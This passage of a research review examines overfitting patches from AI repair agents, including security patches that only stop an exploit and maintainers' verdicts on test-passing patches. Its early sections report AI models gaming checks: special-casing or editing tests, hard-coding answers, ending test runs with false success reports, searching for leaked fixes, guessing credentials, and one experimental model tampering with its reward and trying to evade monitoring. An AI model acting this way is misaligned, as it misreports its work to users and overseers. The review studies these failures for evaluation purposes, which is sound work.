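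Suppose a model attempts a hard task 100 times and produces 1 real repair, 4 special-cased patches and 95 failures. If training multiplies the chance of every rewarded action by the same factor, the ratio of real repairs to special-cased patches stays at 1 to 4. Once the failures disappear, the model special-cases the tests 80% of the time. On an easier task that starts with 80 real repairs and 4 special-cased patches, it would do so about 5% of the time. Real training is less simple, but the example shows why hard tasks with weak or exposed tests are a likely source of special-casing.

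The shortcut a model takes depends on what the training environment exposes. A model can special-case tests it can see and tamper with tests it can edit. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how a model can also earn the reward by finding the developers' later fix when the repository's stored history still contains it.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* describes an experiment in which Anthropic taught a model about several exploits, such as ending a test run early with a false report of success. Anthropic then trained the model on coding environments that were open to those exploits and that it had used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7. A commentary on the experiment, *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), quotes the finding that models trained this way learned to exploit their rewards pervasively.

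In use, Sonnet 3.7 tended to hard-code expected values and write solutions that were too narrow, according to a passage that Taucher (2025) quotes from the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic's published report on those models' abilities and safety. The timing is consistent with a cause in training, but the experimental model had been taught the exploits beforehand, so the experiment does not show that Sonnet 3.7 acquired the habit in the same way.

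*Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments known to be exploitable. In simulated evaluations, that model tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. A smaller problem arose during the training of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that some computer-use environments inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and that related reward hacking appeared in environments outside that training. Anthropic removed the affected environments from later training runs.

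Rewarding a model for passing tests does not always produce shortcuts. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that no training run that was feasible to study produced them at a high rate. Many of the apparent exploits were honest but faulty attempts that passed weak tests. Similarly, in the worked example, a model that never special-cased a test during training would never be rewarded for doing so.

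Zhong and colleagues did not investigate what caused the behaviour, but they note that models from different companies behaved differently, which suggests that size alone does not explain it. Gui attributes the search for leaked fixes to training environments that contained them, but examined finished models and did not train any to test this explanation.

### Rates across model generations

Rates from different evaluations are hard to compare because the tasks, instructions and definitions differ, so the safest comparisons are between models evaluated on the same test. Even one developer's series of results can contain errors, and Anthropic (2025) had to correct the impossible-task rates in its Claude 4 system card. The last two rows of the next table come from *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026.

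| Evaluation | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench, one changed value | Claude Sonnet 3.7: 70% | Claude Sonnet 4: 48% |
| ImpossibleBench, one changed value | o3: 39% | GPT-5: 76% |
| ImpossibleBench, contradictory tests | o3: 49% | GPT-5: 54% |
| Anthropic's impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction against shortcuts | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Claude Mythos Preview: 20.0% |

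The ImpossibleBench rows use its SWE-bench tasks. The figures fall in all three Claude comparisons and rise in both OpenAI comparisons. The OpenAI comparisons cover only two models, both from 2025, which is too few to establish a trend.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports that Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully in training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. When its coding environment contained a leaked answer, the rate at which it used the answer without telling the user was similar to that of earlier models and much lower than that of Claude Opus 5. This rate has therefore not fallen steadily with each release.

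Independent evaluators do not report a general decline. Every model AISI monitored on its cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, and the rate was not clearly related to the model's ability. AISI infers that the details of training matter as well as capability. These tasks do not involve repairing code, so the rates do not apply to patches, but they suggest that progress on one developer's coding evaluation may not extend to other kinds of work.

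Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, examined shortcuts that rely on access to known fixes in public coding benchmarks. It found them far more common among newer models, though GPT models did not show the same increase. Under a stricter setup, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, fell from 91.2% to 82.0%. As with contamination, a copied fix is usually correct, so it does not raise the overfitting share.

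Gui looked for the same behaviour where no fix was available. The models analysed 20 problems from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, with no network access and no later commits in the repository. Nearly every model still searched for the answer at least once, mostly on the hardest problems. However, the definition of a suspicious search is broad enough to include listing installed packages, which might be a legitimate step in several of the tasks because they concern failed builds or package dependencies.

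ImpossibleBench found the opposite relationship with difficulty, with agents taking more shortcuts on tasks that were easier in their original form. The two results are compatible. An agent that repairs an easy fault in a solvable task has no reason to look for a shortcut, but an agent in ImpossibleBench that quickly finds the real repair still has a failing test and plenty of turns left to try to make it pass.

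### Ability, training and instructions

These results support two interpretations of what happens as models improve. One is that greater ability makes shortcuts easier to find. GPT-5 needed a good understanding of both the program and the test to create its object that equals any string, and a weaker model might have failed. Zhong and colleagues also found that giving agents more elaborate tools for the SWE-bench tasks raised both their success on the original tasks and their shortcut rates.

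The other reading is that better training and clearer instructions make models less likely to use the shortcuts they can find. The declines in shortcut use among Claude models support this, as do the effects of instructions. Under the strictest LiveCodeBench instructions, GPT-5 took the shortcut on 1% of problems and the older o3 on 33%. Anthropic's instruction against shortcuts lowered the rate by 17.5 percentage points for Mythos Preview but by only 7.5 points for Opus 4.6.

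Both readings can be true, since a stronger model may have more ways to defeat a test and also respond better when told not to. It is less certain how well models follow that instruction in long tasks, since GPT-5 still took the shortcut on 54% of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks under strict instructions.

### From impossible tasks to ordinary repair

Impossible tasks show what an agent does when it can't solve a problem honestly, but not how often that happens in ordinary repair. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, suppose a weak model gets stuck on 40 and takes a shortcut on 20% of those, while a strong model gets stuck on only 5 but takes a shortcut on 80%. If all their other patches are correct, the weak model returns 60 correct patches and 8 shortcuts, so 12% of its patches overfit. The strong model returns 95 correct patches and 4 shortcuts, so 4% overfit. The strong model returns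 half as many shortcuts even though it is four times as likely to take one when stuck.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary work because its tasks are solvable. Agents wrote 30 programs from scratch, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. They could see tests of individual features, but not the withheld tests, which combined those features as a user would. Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the withheld ones.

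The difference between the two pass rates also tended to grow with program size. The largest difference was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines. Size was only a rough guide, because some large programs were easy to divide into separate parts.

One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the test inputs in a table and looked up the answers. Zhao and colleagues treat any difference between the pass rates on the visible and withheld tests as reward hacking, but an agent can also fail the withheld tests because it tried to make the features work together and couldn't. The difference is therefore an upper limit on deliberate shortcuts, though users get a faulty program either way.

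In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tried to identify shortcuts directly, in an environment where agents could easily hard-code answers or edit the test files. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective at detecting shortcuts in unambiguous cases, and adding withheld tests improved detection only slightly. A withheld test can show that a program is wrong, but telling a shortcut from a mistake still requires reading the code or the agent's reasoning.

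Impossible tasks can also arise in practice, because real test suites contain errors. For example, the flipt test in SWE-bench Pro passed only if the program reproduced a developer's mistake. An agent that could see such a test would face much the same choice as in ImpossibleBench, often without an instruction to stop or a way to report the problem.

The high shortcut rates do not apply directly to SWE-bench scores, because SWE-bench agents cannot see the grading tests. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests almost eliminated shortcuts. Incomplete fixes and logic errors better explain most of the wrong patches that the SWE-bench audits found. The risk of special-casing is greater when a developer gives an agent the full test suite and accepts the patch because it passes those tests.

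## Security patches accepted because the exploit no longer crashes the program

Automated vulnerability repair uses the same loop as other program repair, but its main test is often a single input that crashes the program, called the *exploit* or proof of concept. Many exploits come from fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs until one crashes it. A sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler adds to the program, reports memory errors such as reading past the end of a buffer. A patch usually passes if the exploit no longer crashes the program and the project's existing tests still pass.

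Unlike an ordinary failing test, an exploit does not include the right output for its input, so a patch can be accepted even if the program does almost anything with that input except crash.

### How an early return passes

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, give an example from PHP. (This is a third Yu, not the one behind UnsatGuided or SWE-ABS.) In simplified form, with one line added by a repair tool:

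```
if (node == NULL) return ERROR;    // added by the tool
invalidate(node->doc);
if (node != NULL) {
    ...                            // normal case
} else {
    ...                            // handles a missing node
}
```

The exploit reaches this code without a node, and the program crashes when it reads `node->doc`. The added line returns before that read, so the patch passes. But the `else` branch, which the developers wrote for missing nodes, can never run. Moving the `invalidate` call into the first branch would stop the crash and keep the `else` branch working.

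Like Kali, a tool could also make the function always return immediately, and the patch would still pass if no existing test used the function. A patch can also remove the symptom by keeping an assertion from failing. An assertion is a check that stops the program when one of the developers' assumptions is false. Yu and colleagues found patches that removed the failing assertion or changed a variable just before it so that the check succeeded. Similarly, the libtiff patches from GenProg's era deleted an overflow check.

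### Fuzzing and comparison with the reference patch

Meta (2025) released AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 C and C++ vulnerabilities found by fuzzing in open-source projects. It also ran a simple repair tool on the 113 whose cause was in a single function. The tool gave a language model the crash report and the source of the functions named in it, and prompted it to rewrite one function. The tool accepted a patch if the program compiled and no longer crashed on the exploit, without running the project's existing tests.

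Meta then applied two stronger checks. The first fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes to look for further crashes, which some filters for ordinary patches, such as Opad, also rely on. The second used differential testing. After the patched code had run, it compared arguments, return values and local variables with those in the developers' repaired version.

With every model, the tool produced an accepted patch for around 60% of the bugs, but only 5 to 11% of the bugs had one that passed both further checks. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 61.1% to 5.3%, so about 91% of its accepted patches failed at least one of them. The models' results were too close for Meta to rank them.

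Llama 4 Maverick produced 73 accepted patches, of which 44 passed the fuzzing and 12 also passed the comparison. Security experts reviewed the 44 by hand and judged only 5 correct. All 5 had passed the comparison, but so had 7 wrong patches. If the 29 patches that failed the fuzzing were also wrong, 68 of the 73 (93%) overfit.

That share is as high as GenProg's, but the tool was very basic. It could change only functions named in the crash report, and the mistake that corrupts a program's memory is often elsewhere. Meta also saw more superficial patches when a model retried within the same conversation. Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar effect from refinement in their experiment.

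### The developers' tests for each fix

When developers fix a vulnerability, they often turn the exploit into a proper test with an expected result. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark called PVBench from 209 C and C++ vulnerabilities with such tests, taken from 20 projects. They left out fixes that added a feature, since no repair tool could be expected to guess the feature.

The study ran three repair tools, each with two language models, five times per vulnerability. A patch was plausible if it stopped the exploit and passed the project's existing tests. The developers' new tests served as withheld tests. The table shows the number of patches.

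| Tool | Model | Plausible | Failed the new tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 873 | 350 | 40% |
| PatchAgent | GPT-4.1 | 798 | 333 | 42% |
| San2Patch | Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 215 | 50% |
| San2Patch | GPT-4.1 | 396 | 191 | 48% |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 303 | 98 | 32% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4.1 | 150 | 63 | 42% |

Of the 2,952 plausible patches, 1,250 (42%) failed the new tests, which lowered the success rate from 47% of attempts to 27%. Claude Sonnet 4 produced more patches that passed the new tests than GPT-4.1 did (945 compared with 757), but the share of its plausible patches that failed was only slightly lower (41% compared with 44%).

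One failure involved PHP's `range` function, which crashed when it treated a value of another type as a string. The tool's patch raised an error unless both arguments were strings. The developers' test calls `range(9.9, '0')`, which should return a list counting down from 9.9 according to PHP's documentation, but the patched version rejects the call. PHP's thousands of existing tests had not covered this case.

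Some of the new tests may be too strict. One test for the XML library libxml2, for example, checks for an exact error message when given a malformed file, so it could reject a patch that reports the same problem in other words. Yu and colleagues compared all 1,250 failures with the developers' patches and attributed 680 to violations of the program's specification and 515 to a misdiagnosed cause. But they counted a cause as misdiagnosed whenever the patch changed a different function from the developers' fix, and a patch in another function can still be correct.

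The new tests also missed some wrong patches. Among the 1,702 patches that passed, Yu and colleagues found 172 that only bypassed a check, for example by removing an assertion or reserving far more memory than the program needed. If all 1,250 patches that failed were also wrong, 48% of the patches tested would be overfitted.

The outcome depended heavily on the vulnerability. For 28% of the vulnerabilities, the tools produced plausible patches in up to 30 attempts, but none passed the new tests. For another 31%, every plausible patch passed. The first group resembles the hardest tasks in the probability model, where more attempts mostly add wrong patches.

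Judging patches against the developers' fix assumes that the fix is correct. *SoK* (2025), a survey of vulnerability repair, cites a finding that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% failing to remove the vulnerability completely and 5% introducing a new one.

### Patches at the place of the crash

A crash report lists the functions that were active when the program crashed (the crash stack), but the mistake may have happened much earlier. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby language. Its compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which its virtual machine carries out. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array, but in one situation it didn't. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory it shouldn't have.

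The developers fixed the compiler, but an agent made the virtual machine check that the value was an array, which stopped the exploit. Similar calls to another method still caused the memory error. If the first argument happened to be an array, the patched program treated it as the full list of arguments and continued with the wrong values, without a crash to reveal the problem.

On SEC-bench, an earlier benchmark of 300 such tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% using a single exploit per task. For 92 of the tasks, the developers' fix was outside the crash stack, but 64% of the agent's patches for those tasks changed a function on the stack.

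Shen and colleagues built PatchBench from 213 C and C++ tasks whose proper fix lies outside the crash stack. They ran each patched program on more crashing inputs, compared its output on harmless inputs with that of a corrected version, and ran the project's unit tests. The top three of 11 agents passed more than 97% of the tasks when tested on only the original exploit, 75 to 82% with the additional crashing inputs, and about half with all the checks. Across the 11 agents, success rates on the original exploit alone were on average 1.83 times those with all the checks, which corresponds to about 45% of accepted patches failing. The share was roughly half for the top three, so the best agents had no clear advantage on this measure. These figures probably overstate the problem for vulnerabilities in general, because the benchmark contains only tasks where a patch at the crash site is likely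 to be wrong.

Another way to test a patch is to look for a new exploit of the same vulnerability that still works. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that does this after accepting a patch. Across 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java, it defeated an accepted patch in 41% of runs. Adding each new exploit to the acceptance criterion produced patches that did better on withheld security tests. One measure rose from 0.781 to 0.847 and another from 0.421 to 0.625.

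### Three generations of one model family

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, compared three Claude models on 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust. (This is not the Le who tested Angelix. Shi and Xing also worked on PVBench.) All three models used the same agent software and were not given the exploit itself. The developers' new tests were again used as the withheld tests. The table counts bugs, with one patch per bug.

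| Model | Exploit stopped | Developers' tests also passed | Share of exploit-stopping patches that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 | 49 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 54 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 | 68 | 33% |

The yield of correct patches, as measured by these tests, rose with each model, but the share of failures fell only with Opus 4.7. A difference of 11 points between two sets of about 100 patches could be due to chance, and Le and colleagues ran each model only once. The projects' existing tests rejected three to six patches per model, so also requiring patches to pass them would lower the shares by about four points at most.

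The results also depended on whether the agent saw the exploit. For the 62 Go bugs, the exploit was a short program that called the faulty code. When Le and colleagues showed this program to Sonnet 4, the number of patches that stopped the exploit rose from 43 to 59, but the number that also passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. The share of exploit-stopping patches that failed those tests therefore rose from 40% to 49%, as one would expect if the model fitted its patches more closely to the test it could see.

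### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest trial of automated vulnerability repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems had about 143 hours to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), they reviewed the patches by hand afterwards, so a patch had to do more than stop the exploit and pass the tests to score.

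Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a study of the competition, what share of each team's patches the organisers counted as correct. The winner, Team Atlanta, had 84% of 37 patches correct, and Trail of Bits had 79% of 24. Shellphish, which fuzzed its patched programs for five minutes before submitting, had all 11 correct. Theori had only 32% of 63 correct, and Fuzzing Brain 23% of 60, mostly because each submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two challenges. Some of the incorrect patches had failed the automatic tests, so these figures do not measure how many patches overfit.

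*ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's own account, reports plausible patches for 42 vulnerabilities, of which the organisers credited 31. The overfitting share is therefore 26% of vulnerabilities, whereas Zhang and colleagues list 16% of counted patches as incorrect. Both accounts give 31 correct patches but use different totals.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two repair agents separately on all 63 vulnerabilities and had experts review every patch that passed the automatic checks. Of the passing patches, 20 of the 53 (38%) from Claude Code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were wrong, as were 26 of the 57 (46%) from MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from Team Atlanta.

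In February 2026, members of the winning team repeated the experiment with ten newer combinations of model and agent software. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best combinations repaired about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities correctly, up from 33 for the older Claude Code, and that about 20% of their test-passing patches were wrong. The weakest combination repaired about 36 correctly, and about 40% of its test-passing patches were wrong. Moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 improved both measures. Each new combination had only one run, while the older result combined three runs, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

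Here, unlike on SWE-bench, better models had a clearly smaller overfitting share, probably because the automatic checks were so easy to pass. Judging by the rounded figures, the best and the weakest combinations each had plausible patches for nearly 60 of the 63 vulnerabilities. A better model could add almost no plausible patches, so it improved by replacing wrong patches with correct ones. On SWE-bench, better models could also add patches for harder tasks.

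The most common fault, found in 55 of the 145 wrong patches, was a change to the program's normal behaviour. Several agents added a sensible check for a missing value, but followed it with an early return that skipped work the program still needed to do. Another 38 patches treated the symptom, for example by enlarging a buffer when the bug was a miscalculated length. But disabling a feature can be the right fix, as in a challenge based on the Java logging library Log4j. The correct patch turned off a dangerous lookup feature completely, while many agents kept it and allowed only certain protocols.

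### Other languages and other faults

Most of this evidence concerns memory errors in C and C++, where sanitizers make crashes easy to detect but a crash may occur far from its cause. In PVBench, patches for null-pointer errors and stack overflows failed the new tests more often than patches for heap overflows and use-after-free errors. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the first two have standard fixes, a null check or a bounds check, which models apply without looking for the cause.

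The problem is smaller in Go and Rust than in C and C++, but still substantial. Based on the pass rates that Le and colleagues report for Sonnet 4, 61% of exploit-stopping patches in C and C++ failed the developers' tests (14 of 23), compared with 40% in Go (17 of 43) and 33% in Rust (7 of 21). The samples are small, and the kinds of bug and the form of the exploit also differed between languages.

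Agents wrote similar patches for the competition's Java programs. When an exploit made a program loop forever, they often capped the number of iterations without fixing the loop. One vulnerability let a malicious archive write files outside its own folder through symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A patch stopped this by rewriting the links, but it should only have checked where they led.

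For ordinary bugs, the failing test usually checks an output, so a patch cannot pass merely by preventing a crash. The 42% from PVBench is therefore a poor estimate for such bugs. It is more relevant when tests check only whether a program finishes without an error, regardless of the language or the kind of fault. Most of libtiff's tests in GenProg's benchmark were of this kind.

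## What maintainers and companies find when they review test-passing patches

Developers who review a patch consider more than whether it fixes the fault, because they will have to maintain the code. They may reject a correct patch that is badly written, or accept an overfitting patch because they miss the flaw. The rejection rate therefore shows how often test-passing patches aren't good enough to use, but it doesn't measure how often they overfit.

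### Maintainers' decisions on SWE-bench patches

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects whether they would merge patches written by agents. The projects were the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx, and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five language models, for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR's breakdown by model covers 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 appear to be failed patches reviewed to check the grading.

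The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would a normal contribution, and METR did not tell them who had written each one. They could not run the tests, but they knew that the patches had passed an automated grader. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had instructed the agents to write any.

The maintainers would have merged roughly a third to a half of the patches that passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 of the reference patches, all of which the projects had already merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR attributes this to noise in the maintainers' decisions and divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing patches. The merge rate was on average 35 percentage points below the benchmark score before the adjustment and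 24 points below after it.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good patches equally often whoever wrote them. If they recognised some of the reference patches because these were already in their projects, the 68% acceptance rate for reference patches is too high and the agents' adjusted rates are too low. Many of the rejected reference patches were close to mergeable, since the maintainers rated about 85% of all reference patches as at least 80% of the way there. When agents' patches that reached the same 80% mark were counted as successes, the adjusted scores were still about half the test scores.

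### Functional faults and poor code

The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection: the patch failed to resolve the issue or contained a bug, it broke other code, or it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only patches rejected for the first two reasons are overfitting patches. METR shows the reasons in a chart but gives no percentages in its text, so the figure of one half cannot be converted into an overfitting share. That figure includes patches that only need tidying and leaves out patches whose faults the maintainers missed. The new tests in SWE-ABS rejected about 20% of accepted patches. This lower rate would be consistent with many of the maintainers' objections being about quality, but that audit covered different agents and many more projects.

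METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that had failed the tests. When it checked 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, it found a valid patch for only one issue. This is hard to reconcile with the much larger numbers of overly strict tests that OpenAI, as well as Aggarwal and Hu, found in SWE-bench Verified. However, METR's sample was small and not random.

### Newer models in METR's study

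The gap between test scores and merge rates did not clearly narrow with newer models. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5). When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only the models that had led the benchmark at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). The gap appeared in all three projects, but it widened only for Sphinx and pytest, not for scikit-learn. METR considers the evidence for a widening gap weak.

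The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many tasks that had previously failed them, but with poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than the Anthropic models, by the maintainers' standards.

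All five models date from 2024 or 2025. AI Beat (2026) gives second-hand results for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on FrontierCode, a benchmark that tries to measure whether a patch is fit to merge. The model reportedly succeeded on 51.8% of a set of 150 tasks and on 13.4% of the hardest 50. These scores do not separate functional faults from poor quality either.

METR's agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were unable to write mergeable patches. It expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

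### Google's repair agent

Companies can test repair agents on private code and ask the engineers who own it about the patches. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent called Passerine on 178 bugs that Google's developers had already fixed. People had reported 78 of the bugs, sanitizers had found 50, and another tool had found the other 50, in which a test's result depended on which tests ran before it. Passerine used Gemini 1.5 Pro and made 20 attempts at each bug.

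Three of the researchers judged the plausible patches. One read each patch and consulted the other two on difficult cases. They counted a patch as correct if it behaved the same way as the reference patch. The table shows numbers of bugs, calculated from the published percentages.

| Who or what reported the bug | Bugs | At least one plausible patch | At least one correct patch | Plausible patches but none correct |
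|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | 50 | 39 (78%) | 31 (62%) | 8 of 39 (21%) |
| Test-order tool | 50 | 34 (68%) | 12 (24%) | 22 of 34 (65%) |
| People | 78 | 20 (25.6%) | 14 (17.9%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

The test-order bugs had the weakest acceptance test. It ran the tests only in the order that had exposed the problem, so a patch could pass even if it left other orders broken. Rondon and colleagues suggest trying more orders. For the bugs that people had reported, the tests came from the developers' fix, and Passerine had no access to them. Even so, 6 of the 20 bugs with a plausible patch had no correct one.

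The last column understates Passerine's overfitting, because it excludes any bug for which at least one of the 20 attempts produced a correct patch. A developer who received a plausible patch at random could get a wrong one even for a bug in the "correct" column.

The choice of bugs also helped. The researchers excluded bugs with screenshots, unreliable tests or fixes of 150 lines or more. They also excluded bugs whose tests required a name or text that nobody could infer from the report or the code, a flaw that makes many SWE-bench tests too strict. This makes the evaluation fairer, but the results do not apply to all of Google's bugs.

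### Showing developers fewer patches

A later Google study, *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), addresses the time developers waste on bad patches by adding two filters to a repair agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Abstention uses a language model to estimate, from the bug report alone, how likely the agent is to succeed, and skips the bug if the estimate is below 50%. Validation runs the available tests, then uses a model to describe what a correct fix should do and to compare the patch with that description in a separate request.

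On 174 bugs reported by people, 11% of the agent's attempts passed the developers' withheld tests. Abstention reduced the set to 39 bugs and raised the rate to 21%. Adding the strictest validation raised it to 53% but left patches for only 12 bugs. At that setting, validation would have shown a developer only 16% of the successful patches, averaged over bugs.

One incorrect patch that passed validation changed how numbers were displayed. The format change requested in the report applied only when a user chose to "burn" points. The developers added a setting and changed it only where necessary, but the agent changed a constant, which removed the decimal point everywhere. The validation step accepted the patch because the model's own description of a correct fix did not limit the change to burning points.

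The researchers also applied the filters to patches that had already passed a test for the bug. For 50 older bugs found by sanitizers, they compared such patches with the reference patches by hand. On average across the bugs, a randomly chosen patch had a 50% chance of being correct. Validation raised this to 65% at best. A developer who instead read four unfiltered patches would find a correct one 74% of the time.

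Validation did not help with data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once without coordination. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that a patch may remove the race by adding a lock, but make other parts of the program wait longer than a Google developer would accept. If so, some of the patches counted as wrong had fixed the race but made the program too slow.

The third set contained 198 Java bugs from live use in which a program tried to use a missing object. The system made up to five attempts per bug and sent one patch to the code's owners, who decided whether to accept it. The researchers judged patches that the owners had not reviewed. Among patches that compiled and passed the existing tests, the average acceptance rate was 38%, and the strictest validation raised it to 62%. The share not accepted before validation, also 62%, is not comparable with the overfitting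 shares for other tools, because some of these bugs may have had no test that reproduced the fault.

### Meta's repairs in production

Meta's Engineering Agent writes a patch when a test fails in code that engineers have already merged. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) reports on its use from February to April 2025. Engineers saw a patch only after it had passed the failing test, a language-model judge and Meta's wider automated tests. The agent published 1,589 patches. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, which is 31.5% of those reviewed and 25.5% of those published.

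The other patches were not necessarily wrong. The researchers classified a sample of 100 comments from engineers. In 47 of them, the engineer said that someone had already fixed the test or that it was unreliable. Another 19 were about partly correct patches that gave the engineer a useful start, and 11 were about patches that ignored how the code was used in production, such as one that would have removed a setting still in use. In six, the engineer disagreed with the agent about whether to change the program or the test. One patch had changed the program when the mistake was a typo in the test.

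Maddila and colleagues report that engineers sometimes merged a less than ideal patch because it improved on the existing code, so a merged patch was not necessarily a complete repair. Conversely, one engineer at first thought the agent had been foolish to disable a check in a test, then realised that this was right because an earlier change had disabled the function being checked.

To evaluate the language-model judge, engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches and found 187 (77%) unacceptable, for reasons including wrong behaviour, outdated libraries and poor style. The judge rejected 72 of those 187 patches, along with 11 of the 57 acceptable ones. Of the 161 patches it accepted, 115 (71%) were unacceptable.

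Meta had deployed automatic repair years earlier, when it was called Facebook. Its tool SapFix proposed fixes for crashes that a testing tool, Sapienz, had found in the company's Android apps. Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* reported that some of the patches had passed human review and gone into production. *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) gives figures from the later SapFix paper, in which developers judged 48% of the patches correct and modified half of those before using them.

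### How companies' results are selected

Each company decides which bugs its tool attempts, and that choice can affect the tool's success rate more than the tool's quality does. Eladawy and colleagues cite results for Getafix, another Facebook tool, whose patches matched the human fix in 12% of cases for some kinds of bug and 91% for others. They also cite a finding that 90% of industrial bugs have no failing test until someone has fixed them. A tool that needs a failing test cannot attempt those bugs, so its success rate excludes them.

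The companies' own employees wrote most of these reports, and a company has little reason to publish an account of a tool that its engineers abandoned. Even so, not all the results are favourable, since engineers merged only about a quarter of the patches that Meta's agent published.

How a tool presents its patches also affects whether engineers accept them. *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg* (2023) reports that engineers accepted more suggestions when the company's tool, B-Assist, placed them inside existing pull requests. Better timing makes a suggestion more convenient, but no more likely to be correct. A high acceptance rate also does not show that patches are correct if reviewers cannot recognise wrong ones, and their ability to do so is easier to measure in an experiment than in a deployment.

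### How wrong patches affect developers

Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, gave five real Java bugs to 95 people, including 44 graduate students and 28 professional engineers. For each bug, a participant saw either the name of the faulty method, a high-quality patch or a low-quality patch. The patches came from GenProg and PAR, and all passed the tests. An earlier group of developers and students had ranked them by how acceptable they looked, so a "high-quality" patch was not necessarily correct.

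The participants submitted 337 patches of their own, and three people compared these with the developers' fixes. When participants were given only the name of the method, 48% of their patches were correct (52 of 109). The rate rose to 71% when they were also given a high-quality patch (82 of 116) and fell to 33% when they were given a low-quality one (37 of 112). The improvement was statistically significant, but the fall was not after allowing for differences between bugs and participants (p = 0.09).

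The effect depended on the bug. For the hardest one, 70% of submissions were correct with the high-quality patch, and none were correct with either of the other aids. For another bug, the low-quality patch deleted the body of a loop, and participants who saw it did as well as those who saw only the method's name. Tao and colleagues suspect that such a crude patch made participants wary.

Based on these averages, if a proportion q of a tool's patches are high-quality, developers' expected success rate is 71q + 33(1 − q) percent. This exceeds the 48% expected with just the name of the faulty method only when q is above roughly 0.4. The true threshold could be lower, because the harm from low-quality patches is uncertain.

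Showing developers several patches does not solve the problem by itself. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) gave developers five plausible patches, one of them correct, for a bug in a C program. The developers put the files side by side and switched between them. They were reluctant to spend time on large patches, which put them at a disadvantage on a bug whose correct patch was large.

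Eladawy and colleagues tested overfitting directly by giving 40 students, with a median of six years' programming experience, four debugging tasks each, drawn from nine Defects4J bugs. The students always had the project's tests. In some tasks they also had a suggested patch, which was either the developers' fix, a correct patch from a repair tool or an overfitting one. All the suggested patches passed the tests, and the students did not know where they came from or whether they were correct.

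Of the participants given a correct suggestion, 93.3% repaired the bug, while 67.5% of those given an overfitting suggestion submitted an overfitting patch. An overfitting suggestion lowered the odds of a correct repair by 65% relative to having only the tests. That reduction would take someone who succeeds half the time down to about 26%.

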